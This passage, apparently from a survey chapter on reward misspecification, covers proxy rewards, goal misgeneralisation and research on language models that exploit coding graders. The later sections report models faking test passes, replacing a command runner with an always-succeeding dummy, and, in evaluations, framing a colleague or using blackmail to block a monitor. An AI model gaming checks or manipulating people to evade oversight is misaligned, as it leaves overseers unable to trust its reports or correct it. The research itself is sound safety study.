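Karwowski and colleagues looked for this rise and fall in small simulated environments, including grids, a walk along a cliff edge, branching trees and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random reward functions, treated one of each pair as the true reward, and mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make ten proxies, each further from the true reward than the last. They then trained on each proxy with increasing optimisation pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments.

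That figure shows that the effect doesn't need an unusual environment, but it's a poor estimate of the risk in practice, because people don't choose proxies by blending random numbers. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built proxies by hand for nine settings, and training on them led to reward hacking (a high proxy reward but a low true reward) in five. They deliberately built flawed proxies, so five in nine isn't an estimate of the usual risk either.

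If the true reward falls only after a turn, one remedy is to stop in time. Suppose the designer is confident that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. The rule is to stop as soon as

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in occupancy) < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward)

where the length is that of the proxy's direction once the irrelevant parts are gone. The left-hand side shrinks as the path veers away from the proxy's direction. When it falls below the threshold, at least one reward within θ of the proxy has started to decrease, and the designer can't rule out that this is the true one.

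In the courier example, the length of the proxy is 3.74 and sin 34° is about 0.56, so the threshold is 2.1. The first stretch gains 3.74 per unit of distance, but the stretch along the edge would gain only 0.71, so the rule stops the driver at the edge, where the true reward is 3.89. A designer who believed the angle was at most 10 degrees would have set the threshold at 0.65, and the driver would have continued until every parcel was in the lobby.

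With a correct θ, the rule prevented the drop in every experiment. But it often stopped too soon, because it guards against every reward that θ allows, and most of those would have kept rising. The average loss was between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment's size and type. Karwowski and colleagues call this somewhat surprising and recommend the method mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

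A more basic objection to using the angle as a distance is that it depends on every state and action, including those the agent never reaches, while a designer usually judges a proxy by the states the agent visits. In a well-known story, the British offered a bounty for dead snakes, and people began to farm snakes. Before there were any farms, each dead snake meant one fewer snake, so anyone using the records to estimate the angle between the bounty and the aim would have found it tiny. The true angle was large, but the records didn't yet include any states with snake farms.

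If this is the typical case, most proxy failures are failures of generalisation, in which the proxy is accurate in one region and worthless in another. A guarantee that assumes a known overall distance then helps only a designer who already knows about the bad region. Karwowski and colleagues suggest ways to estimate θ, such as paying for expert judgements of the true reward, but they concede that if the estimate is too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

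### Why almost every proxy is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy and a true reward as hackable if there are two policies such that switching from one to the other raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable and would be safe under any amount of optimisation.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all of which matter equally to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally but leaves out the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because the omitted room is never worth more than a rewarded one. Changing the value of one room can make an unhackable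 proxy hackable. If the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, while the owner would prefer the kitchen.

Even the safe version fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.5. The proxy without the kitchen ranks the first robot higher, 0.6 to 0.5, but the true reward ranks the second higher, 1.5 to 0.6.

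Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning it scores every policy the same. This is because the set of policies has volume, so when two rewards point in different directions, some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because both sets still have volume. An unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward is guaranteed to exist only for a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones.

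The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. One misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never come near either policy. They remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters if its reward gives no credit for that. They also note that, with some care, people have usually avoided reward hacking in practice. The theorem therefore shows that a proxy's safety nearly always depends on which policies the agent can reach and is likely to try, not that the proxy will fail. Both the reachable policies and the likely ones can change with the environment.

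### The same proxy under new dynamics

The reward function plays no part in the shape of the polytope, but the dynamics do. Every achievable occupancy measure has to satisfy a balance equation for each state s′:

Σ over a of η(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ over s, a of P(s′ | s, a) η(s, a)

where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The agent can be in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there from somewhere else. Changing P changes which lists of numbers satisfy these equations, and so moves the faces and corners of the solid. The angle between two rewards can change as well, because it depends on which differences between them matter to the agent's options.

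Suppose the lobbies on the courier firm's old routes were locked, so a driver who tried to leave a parcel there had to hand it over instead. The triangle then shrinks to a single edge, from "always drive past" to "always hand over". Along that edge the proxy and the true reward rise together, so the angle between them is zero and the driver can optimise the proxy as hard as they like without doing any harm. Unlocking the lobbies adds the third corner, "always leave in the lobby". A driver who maximises the fee now leaves every parcel there, and the true reward per parcel falls from 5 to 3, even though the fee, the firm's aim and the driver's skill have not changed.

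The advantage table that misled the robot with swapped motors is a more extreme case. With the original wiring, it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, so it passes even the strict test of unhackability. With the wires swapped, the policy it ranks highest is the worst one for the designer. A proxy that works in one environment, even under heavy optimisation, may therefore not be safe in another.

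Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) go much further in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a theoretical argument about a fixed proxy reward that depends only on outcomes. They assume that the proxy carries no information about the agent's environment beyond what the designer's aim already carries. The agent then learns the environment thoroughly and maximises the proxy.

They compare the result with two baselines. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world into something that nobody wants. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two outcomes. They prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent falls below this threshold unless the designer supplies an impractically large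 amount of information about the true reward. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and even gives valuable results.

How far this applies to real systems depends partly on the independence assumption. A designer who rewrites the reward after watching the agent misbehave puts information about the environment into the proxy, which the model doesn't account for. The assumption seems more reasonable for an environment nobody has seen in advance.

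### Treating the written reward as evidence

Most designers have some environment in mind when they write a reward, and *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent should make use of this. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward for getting there quickly while keeping off the grass where possible. The robot then meets lava. Alice would have penalised lava if she had thought of it, but her reward doesn't account for it, and the robot drives straight in.

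This failure does not require extra optimisation, since a mediocre planner would take the same route. The robot's mistake is to treat Alice's reward as a complete statement of what she wants. It could instead treat the reward as evidence about her aim, which is good evidence only where she had reason to check it. She tested the robot on ground without lava, where a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced exactly the same behaviour. Her choice of a reward without that penalty is therefore not evidence of her opinion of lava.

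To make this precise, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe each route by its features, such as the number of steps on each kind of ground, and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights w. The robot first works out how it would have behaved in the training environment under the written reward, and calls the average features of that behaviour φ̃. It then rates each candidate for the true weights:

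P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is how plausible w was beforehand, and β is how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing rewards. A candidate becomes more plausible if Alice's reward would have led to good results by that candidate's standard. The divisor Z(w) corrects for candidates that rate all behaviour highly. There was no lava in training, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero and the lava weight drops out of the calculation. The robot therefore learns a good deal about dirt and grass but stays exactly as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

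Computing Z(w) exactly requires solving a planning problem for every reward Alice could have written. One approximation replaces her reward with imaginary demonstrations. The robot treats φ̃ as the features an expert produced in these demonstrations, with β setting their number, and then applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

To stay out of the lava, the robot has to be averse to risk as well as uncertain about the lava's reward. Suppose the direct route takes four steps, one of them on lava, and a detour takes eight steps on dirt. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and the robot assigns equal probability to the lava adding +1, 0 or −1. The lava adds nothing on average, so the direct route scores −0.4 and the detour −0.8, and a robot that maximises the average drives through the lava. A robot that judges each route by its worst case scores the direct route −1.4 and the detour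 −0.8, so it takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with training maps of 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and test maps that included 5 per cent lava. They counted the runs in which the robot touched lava. In one version, the reward had no useful weight for lava. In the other, two sensors had always agreed in training, but in the test lava produced the reading for grass on one and the reading for the target on the other. In both versions, the robot that treated its reward as evidence avoided lava more often than the one that took its reward literally.

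It also did so in a harder version, where the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw numbers per cell. All methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, because it labeled some lava cells as targets.

This is a good reply to the first premise of the argument against reward, because a proxy tied to one environment can be repaired by remembering which environment it was. But a risk-averse robot avoids everything new, even when it is valuable. In the example above, it takes the detour even if the strange ground is worth +1. Its choices also depend on what it treats as the zero point for comparing rewards, which makes no difference to a robot that maximises the average. And the method works only if the candidate rewards include one close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will be better for the robot to use its uncertainty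 to decide when to ask the designer.

### When a means earns a reward of its own

The designer in the lava example left something out, but designers can also put in too much, by rewarding steps towards the aim as if they were part of it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a little of this can ruin a policy. Its example has three states: a common state (where the agent spends most of its time), a means and an end. Their true rewards are 0, −1 and M respectively.

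The agent can choose "move" or "stay". In the common state, "move" succeeds with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. From the means, "move" always leads to the end, and from the end the agent always returns to the common state. "Stay" keeps the agent in the common state or the means. Success is the average reward per step over the long run, without discounting.

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves waits 100 steps on average in the common state, spends one step at the means and one at the end, and starts again. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 every 102 steps, an average of 0.186 per step, and no policy does better. Suppose the designer wants to encourage progress and changes the reward for the means from −1 to 0.2, a hundredth of the reward for the end.

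| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 0.198 | 0.186 |
| Move to the means and stay there | 0.200 | −1 |

An agent that maximises the proxy reaches the means and stays there, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward. The end is still worth a hundred times as much per visit, but each visit commits the agent to another long wait, whereas it can collect the small reward for the means on every step.

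If we remove the "stay" action at the means, an agent that arrives there has to go on to the end, and the bottom row of the table disappears. The agent can then either stay in the common state for a proxy reward of 0 or keep moving for 0.198. It keeps moving and earns the best possible true reward, so the proxy is now harmless. Geometrically, the achievable long-run frequencies formed a triangle with one corner at "always at the means", and removing "stay" there cuts off that corner.

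A designer who tested the agent in the version without "stay" would see perfect behaviour. Adding "stay" later would lower the average true reward from 0.186 to −1, even with the same reward function and strength of optimisation.

Marklund and colleagues also treat the mistake more generally, as a confusion of reward with value. A state's value includes everything that it leads to, so the means has a high value even though being there is unpleasant. They consider proxies that mix the two:

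proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

up to a positive scale factor and a constant. (This β is a share between 0 and 1, and has nothing to do with the β for Alice's skill.) With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the value of the means is about 18.6 higher than that of the common state. The agent gets stuck there as soon as the share of value in the mixture exceeds about 6 per cent. Potential shaping also uses values, but it does no such harm, because it pays for changes in value, and an agent that stays put can't keep collecting them.

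People can introduce this confusion without writing a reward. A common way to learn a reward is to ask people which of two short stretches of behaviour they prefer, and to assume that they compare only the rewards within each stretch. But someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables and choose them for their health. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people take the future into account and the comparisons are between single steps, the learned reward converges to the value function. In the three-state example, the agent then stays at the means forever if M is greater than about 1.01.

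They see the same pattern in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and others, in which agents were trained to play Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It could collect the learned reward for being on the ladder indefinitely, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game.

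This mistake is dangerous when states with a high true reward are hard to revisit, and a state that leads to them is easy to revisit or remain in but has little or negative true reward. Both conditions depend on the environment's dynamics, so a change in the environment can create or remove them. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that real learned rewards are exact mixtures of reward and value. But the arithmetic doesn't require an exact mixture, because any proxy that assigns a reward above about 0.198 to the state leading to the high reward has the same effect.

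### Rewards tuned to one learner

Sutton and Barto's textbook advises designers to use the reward to tell the agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. Few people follow this advice, because a reward that arrives only on success is hard to learn from. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92 per cent had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error, adjusting the numbers until the agent learned quickly and did well.

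A reward designed this way may suit the learner on which the expert tested it. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfit if it performs better than some alternative in the designer's own set-up but worse than that alternative across a wider range of algorithms, settings and environments. They tested this in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 on each step. Its task is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so a reward function consists of four numbers. Booth and colleagues had 5,196 functions to compare after removing those that obviously encoded the wrong task.

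Booth and colleagues compared reward functions while varying the discount factor, the learning rate and the learning algorithm. Some reward functions led to good results with one set-up and poor results with another. When they ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the actual task, the rankings from different set-ups were largely uncorrelated. So a reward function can stop working well when engineers replace the learning algorithm, even if the environment stays the same.

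They then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function for this task. Of these experts, 68 per cent overfitted the reward to their other choices. Even in this simple grid, 53 per cent wrote a reward function whose optimal policy differed significantly from what they intended. Booth and colleagues attribute this partly to how the experts understood rewards. They tended to treat each number as a rating of how good a situation is compared with the others, although the algorithm adds the numbers up over time.

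Suppose the agent receives 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.9 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both. This ranking is sensible, but an agent that stays at the water and drinks earns about 0.9 per step. If the corners are three steps apart, an agent that does the task properly eats for about ten steps, walks three steps to the water while hungry and thirsty, drinks, and walks three steps back, earning roughly 10.6 over 17 steps, or 0.62 per step. The agent therefore earns more by drinking forever and never eating, because the reward treats not being thirsty as an end when it is only a means.

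These results partly support the first premise. They support the complaint that hand-made rewards apply more narrowly than they appear to. But the reward that only counts the steps when the agent isn't hungry encodes the task correctly for every learner, so the experts' trouble came from the numbers they added to speed up learning.

### Reward models for language

For language models, the reward is often a neural network too. People compare pairs of responses, a network called a reward model learns to score the preferred one higher, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly. The human comparisons cover only some kinds of text, so, as with the unseen lava, the reward model may have to score kinds that were missing from its training.

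A reward model's training data determines which inputs count as unseen. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares explicit reward models, which have an extra output for the score, with implicit ones, which derive the score from the probabilities that the language model gives to the response. The experiments used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. After training on general chat, the reward models judged new chat responses, the same responses paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and responses about mathematics and code. This separates a change of wording from a change of subject. For reward models trained on mathematics, chat was the unfamiliar subject.

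Training a language model against a reward model also produces unfamiliar inputs without any outside change, because the language model starts to write things that were rare or absent in the comparisons used to train the reward model. In *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang, Abate and colleagues (2024) use the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where the reward model has a low average error on its data, but the policy that maximises its score does much worse than the best possible policy. They also prove that a sufficiently low average error rules out this mismatch.

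A "sufficiently low" average error can mean a very small one. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common responses, the best worth 9 and one worth nothing. A reward model that scores the worthless response 10 and all the others correctly has an average error of only 0.01, but a language model that maximises the score will still produce the worthless response every time. To rule this out, the average error has to be below 0.009. If the worthless response occurred one time in a million and the others were still equally common, the limit would be 0.000009.

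In a 2023 study recounted by Karwowski and colleagues, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of heavy optimisation. They used one reward model as a "gold standard", trained other reward models to imitate it, and then optimised language models against the imitations. The gold-standard score rose at first and then fell. It fell less with larger reward models and with more training data, which suggests that better coverage allows more optimisation before the score starts to fall.

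## When the reward is right and the agent learns something else

In the failures described so far, the training reward differed from what the designer wanted. An agent can also learn the wrong aim from the right reward. Designers usually freeze the policy after training and stop computing rewards, so in a new environment even a perfect reward function helps only to the extent that it shaped the policy during training.

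Suppose the corridor robot's reward function gives it 2 for reaching its charging station, wherever the station is, and the robot can see the station. In training, the station is always at the right exit. The robot learns value estimates, such as 1.31 for cell 5 and 2.00 for cell 9. The aim that best describes its behaviour could be "reach the station" or "go right", since both predict the same steps in every training episode.

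In the next building, the station is at the left exit. The reward function is still correct and would give 2 for going left. But the old value estimates may still be highest in cell 9, and a robot that has learned to go right will walk to the empty exit.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The game generates new levels automatically, so memorising a few sequences of moves isn't enough. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) changed the game so that the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin, which also ended the level. Once the agents played these levels well, the experimenters put the coin in random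 places. The agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or dies. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because a competent agent with the wrong aim can steer towards arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

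To make "pursues something" precise, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares two explanations of the agent's path: a mixture of goal-directed agents, each with its own reward function, and a mixture of arbitrary fixed policies. If the agent earns little reward but its path is more probable under the first mixture than the second, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy walking to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the paper relies on observed behaviour for CoinRun.

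Moving the coin is a feature change. Running and jumping work as before and the designer still wants the coin, but reaching the end of the level no longer means reaching the coin. Improving the reward function alone would not have helped, because "10 for the coin" is already what the designer wants. On the training levels it also gives the same rewards as "10 for reaching the end", so nothing in training favours one aim over the other. Raising the coin's reward to 100 would strengthen both aims equally.

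When the coin was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably in the test, and more randomisation helped further. But a little variation isn't always enough. In a maze where the cheese had been in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues let it appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

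When training is consistent with more than one goal, what the agent learns depends on what the network and the learning algorithm pick up most easily. Agents that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. In another maze, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. When the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. They had learned to pursue the means even though the designer, unlike those in the previous section, rewarded only the end.

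The CoinRun agents' value estimates also matched neither the reward nor their behaviour. The training method, PPO, uses one component to choose actions (the actor) and another to estimate values (the critic). The critic gave high values to states at the end of the level whether or not there was a coin, even though the reward was for the coin. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor that followed it would have stayed there, but the agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got that far.

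### Training on the levels with the greatest regret

Randomising the coin's position is easy once somebody has noticed the problem. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that doesn't require the designer to know which wrong aim the agent might learn. They use regret, the gap between the best return possible in a level and the return the agent gets.

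Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding the cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 per cent of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 in each of the other mazes, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. If training stops once the average is within a tolerance of 0.02 of the best, it can end with this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training allows this outcome whenever the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the learned one is no larger than the tolerance.

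Suppose an adversary always picks training levels to maximize the mouse's regret. It will choose mazes with the cheese away from the corner, where the mouse's regret can be close to 1, so the mouse no longer passes. The paper's second theorem shows that any policy whose worst-case regret is within a tolerance ε of the smallest achievable stays within ε of the best return after deployment, however often each level occurs, as long as the levels come from the same set as in training.

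They tested this on three grid mazes. In two of them, ordinary training on random levels taught the agent the right aim only when about 10 per cent of levels separated the aims. In the third, 1 per cent was enough. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, every regret-based method worked at 1 per cent. The strongest version edited existing levels to make new ones and computed the best possible return exactly. It worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

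The practical versions were less reliable because they had to estimate the best possible return from the highest score achieved so far. In the maze with keys and chests, the agent rarely scored well by chance on the levels that mattered, so the adversary underestimated the agent's regret there. One regret-based method then did worse than ordinary random training.

The theorems also assume that the reward is correct in the levels the adversary finds. These are rare situations, where a designer is least likely to have checked the reward, as with the lava in the previous section. Training on them can fix goal misgeneralisation only if the reward is correct there too.

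### Is reward what a trained agent optimises?

Alex Turner made a more general claim in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. In common methods of deep reinforcement learning, the reward determines how the algorithm changes the network's weights. After a high reward, the algorithm strengthens the computations that led to the action. The network doesn't have to receive the reward as an input or represent it.

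In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The computations active at that moment are probably about the rubbish and the bin, so the reward strengthens those. It would strengthen a tendency to seek the button press only if computations about the button were contributing to the robot's behaviour when the reward arrived. Turner concludes that we shouldn't assume an agent trained on reward will try to maximise reward or take over the mechanism that delivers it.

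The agents in CoinRun fit this account because they ran past the only source of reward. An alternative explanation is that they were seeking reward but wrongly expected to find it at the end of the level. The result with the permeable wall is evidence against this, because the agents left the place where the critic's estimate was highest. This assumes that the critic's estimate is the agent's expectation of reward.

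The claim does not hold for every reinforcement learning agent. In the corridor, an agent that has the reward function and the dynamics and computes its policy by Bellman updates optimises the reward by construction. An agent that learns a world model and plans with it is a harder case. If it searches for plans with high predicted reward, then reward seems to be its target too.

Turner's essay quotes Steven Byrnes, who had already discussed such agents in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. Byrnes assumes that the agent can't evaluate the real reward function on imaginary situations, so it has to learn from experience to predict reward and plan using those predictions, which he calls its desires. A separate process compares the predictions with the actual rewards and adjusts them when the two differ, using crude rules about which part of the agent's model deserves the credit.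 The agent therefore plans towards whatever received the credit, such as food or friendship in humans, and generally not towards the reward signal.

An agent of this kind might still learn about its own reward signal and come to pursue it, which is known as wireheading. Byrnes points out that earlier learning can prevent this. A child learns early that eating candy predicts a reward, and much later that certain brain signals predict it too. By then the reward is no longer a surprise, so the adjusting process has nothing to correct and gives the brain signals no credit. Byrnes thinks a weak drive, in which reward is one desire among many, is more likely than a strong one that overrides all other desires. On this view, an agent's ability to plan doesn't justify assuming that it maximises reward, but it doesn't rule out reward-seeking either.

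Turner's mechanism leaves the same possibility open. If an agent trains on thousands of different tasks whose successful behaviours share little except a high score, computations about scoring may be active whenever a reward arrives, and training would then strengthen them. Whether this happens in practice has to be tested, and language models are now the main place to do so.

### Does exploiting a grader spread to other behaviour?

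Developers often train language models to code by running tests on the programs the models write. A model can pass without solving the problem, for instance by making the program exit before any test runs. The tests are then a flawed proxy, which explains why a model learns to exploit them but leaves open what it does on tasks without those tests.

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave more broadly, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which a model learned from examples to write insecure code without warning the user, and then also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that bad behaviour spread in a similar way in models that had learned to exploit the graders in the company's own coding tasks.

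In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with four openly available models. They made programming tasks vulnerable to three exploits. In one version, the prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them. In another, they first trained the model on about 70,000 artificial documents describing the exploits.

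They then ran six evaluations for misbehaviour, two of which mattered most. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and can frame a human colleague to get its own programme expanded. In the other, it can use blackmail to block the introduction of a system that would detect misaligned reasoning.

| Model | How it learned of the exploits | Framed a colleague | Disrupted the monitor | Average of six evaluations |
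|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 18% | 1% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 27% | 7% | 6.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4% | 18% | 4.1% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

The top three rows are runs that Golechha and colleagues singled out as especially misaligned, while the bottom four are all the runs that learned to exploit the grader from documents alone. The misbehaviour behind the averages is very uneven. In the run that averaged 12.8 per cent, framing a colleague accounts for almost 11 of those points. Olmo 7B also became slightly more misaligned in a control run without exploits, so its increase is less clear than it looks in the table. Golechha and colleagues concluded that the models consistently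 learned to exploit the graders, but misbehaviour did not consistently follow.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found even less. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a more varied set of coding tasks without describing the exploits in prompts or documents, and the models found many on their own. GPT-OSS replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success, and it often wrote "let's cheat" before an attempt. When asked to write a compression algorithm, the models sometimes saved the uncompressed data in a file and returned a short string in its place.

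Both models also tried to exploit graders more often in unfamiliar settings, including a chess task where they could cheat against the opposing program. But they scored about zero on the same kinds of misbehaviour evaluations, except in the blackmail scenario, which Kimi already failed sometimes before training. When Yudelson and Ivanov added a prompt partway through training that called exploits a sign of a broken, misaligned model, exploitation dropped briefly and then recovered, and the misbehaviour scores barely changed.

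The two models did not learn a general drive for reward either. In one maze task, a model could find the reward function by looking through the files, and the function was easy to exploit. A model exploited it the few times it found it, but usually didn't look very hard. An agent that aimed at reward itself should have improved wherever there was reward to gain. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of tricks and a moderate tendency to use them, though they acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might produce something more general. Other agents have seemed more interested in grading. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents involved in a break-in during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

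A network can also change internally and still pass behavioural tests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of grader exploitation. The model gave no misaligned answers on the main measure, but an internal feature associated with a toxic persona was more active than in a comparison model, though less active than in models trained on bad advice or insecure code.

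### The same exploits with a different prompt

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that reward alone doesn't determine how training affects behavior on other tasks. They gave Llama 3.3 70B 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that a correct solution could fail, and included hints about possible exploits in the prompt. The model learned to exploit the tests almost every time and became more misaligned on other tasks. In further runs, they added a line such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to exploit the tests, but its misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to do so.

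This technique is called inoculation prompting. The tests rewarded the same exploits with or without the added line, so a change in the reward function can't explain the difference. What the model learned from training depended on how the prompt presented its behaviour.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this attitude in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented exploiting graders as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model approved of the practice, even under hostile questioning. But after reinforcement learning, its combined misalignment scores were higher, ranging from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for models trained without the documents.

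In a separate test, documents linking grader exploitation to a particular style of moral reasoning did make the model adopt that style once it learned to exploit graders. Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, but their result is a reason not to judge a model's aim by what the model says it is.

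### Removing the exploits or limiting their effects

Developers can also try to remove the exploits. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of language models, describes a separate agent that searched the training tasks for leaks and weaknesses. It found many exploits that the developers had not seen in training. They fixed these and repeated the search until the agent found no more. This improves the reward, but exploits may remain that the agent was not good enough to find.

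When some exploits remain, developers can change the training instead. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared penalties for detected exploitation with inoculation prompting in a small model, Qwen3-4B. One of its tasks let the model overwrite the tests for its code, and the other gave it partial credit for flattery in medical conversations. The best interventions performed as well as training without exploits and didn't significantly increase exploitation, though imperfect detection remained a problem.

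The evidence for inoculation prompting is mixed. In the experiments at the UK AI Security Institute, prompts that permitted or encouraged exploits produced the highest rates of misbehaviour on two evaluations, the opposite of what Jose and Stastny found. Golechha, Black and Bloom agreed with a commenter that the low rates and wide error bars made this result hard to interpret. Anthropic also notes on its Alignment Science Blog that it can be hard to tell in advance which prompts will work, and that the effect sometimes weakened with longer training.

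Dubiński and colleagues found that the usual tests can miss misaligned behaviour. They used supervised training on examples, not reinforcement learning. After training on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code. But when the prompt asked for answers in the format of a Python string, a model trained with only 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time.

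Further training on up to 10,000 harmless examples did not reliably remove the effect. After inoculation prompting, prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt could also trigger misbehaviour, even if they meant the opposite. Training on the model's own outputs or including written reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A developer who asks only standard questions can therefore miss the misbehaviour, just as someone who tests a CoinRun agent only on levels with the coin at the end will never see it run past the coin.

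## How fast Bellman updates follow a change

An agent that has the right reward function and plans with it can't pursue the wrong goal the way the CoinRun agents did. But it computed its values for the old environment, so it has to recompute them after a change. The second premise of the argument against reward is that recomputing them is slow.

Adapting to a change can be slow in terms of computation or experience. Even an agent that knows what has changed may need many Bellman updates to work out how to respond. If it doesn't know, it has to find out by acting in the environment, which may take thousands of steps.

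### Cutting the reward at one exit

Suppose the reward at the left exit of the solved corridor drops from 4 to 1, while the right exit still gives 2 and the discount is 0.9. From cell 5, walking left is now worth 0.66 and walking right 1.31, so the agent should go right instead of left. Suppose also that the agent knows the new reward and starts from its old table of values. Each sweep updates all nine cells at once, using the values from the previous sweep.

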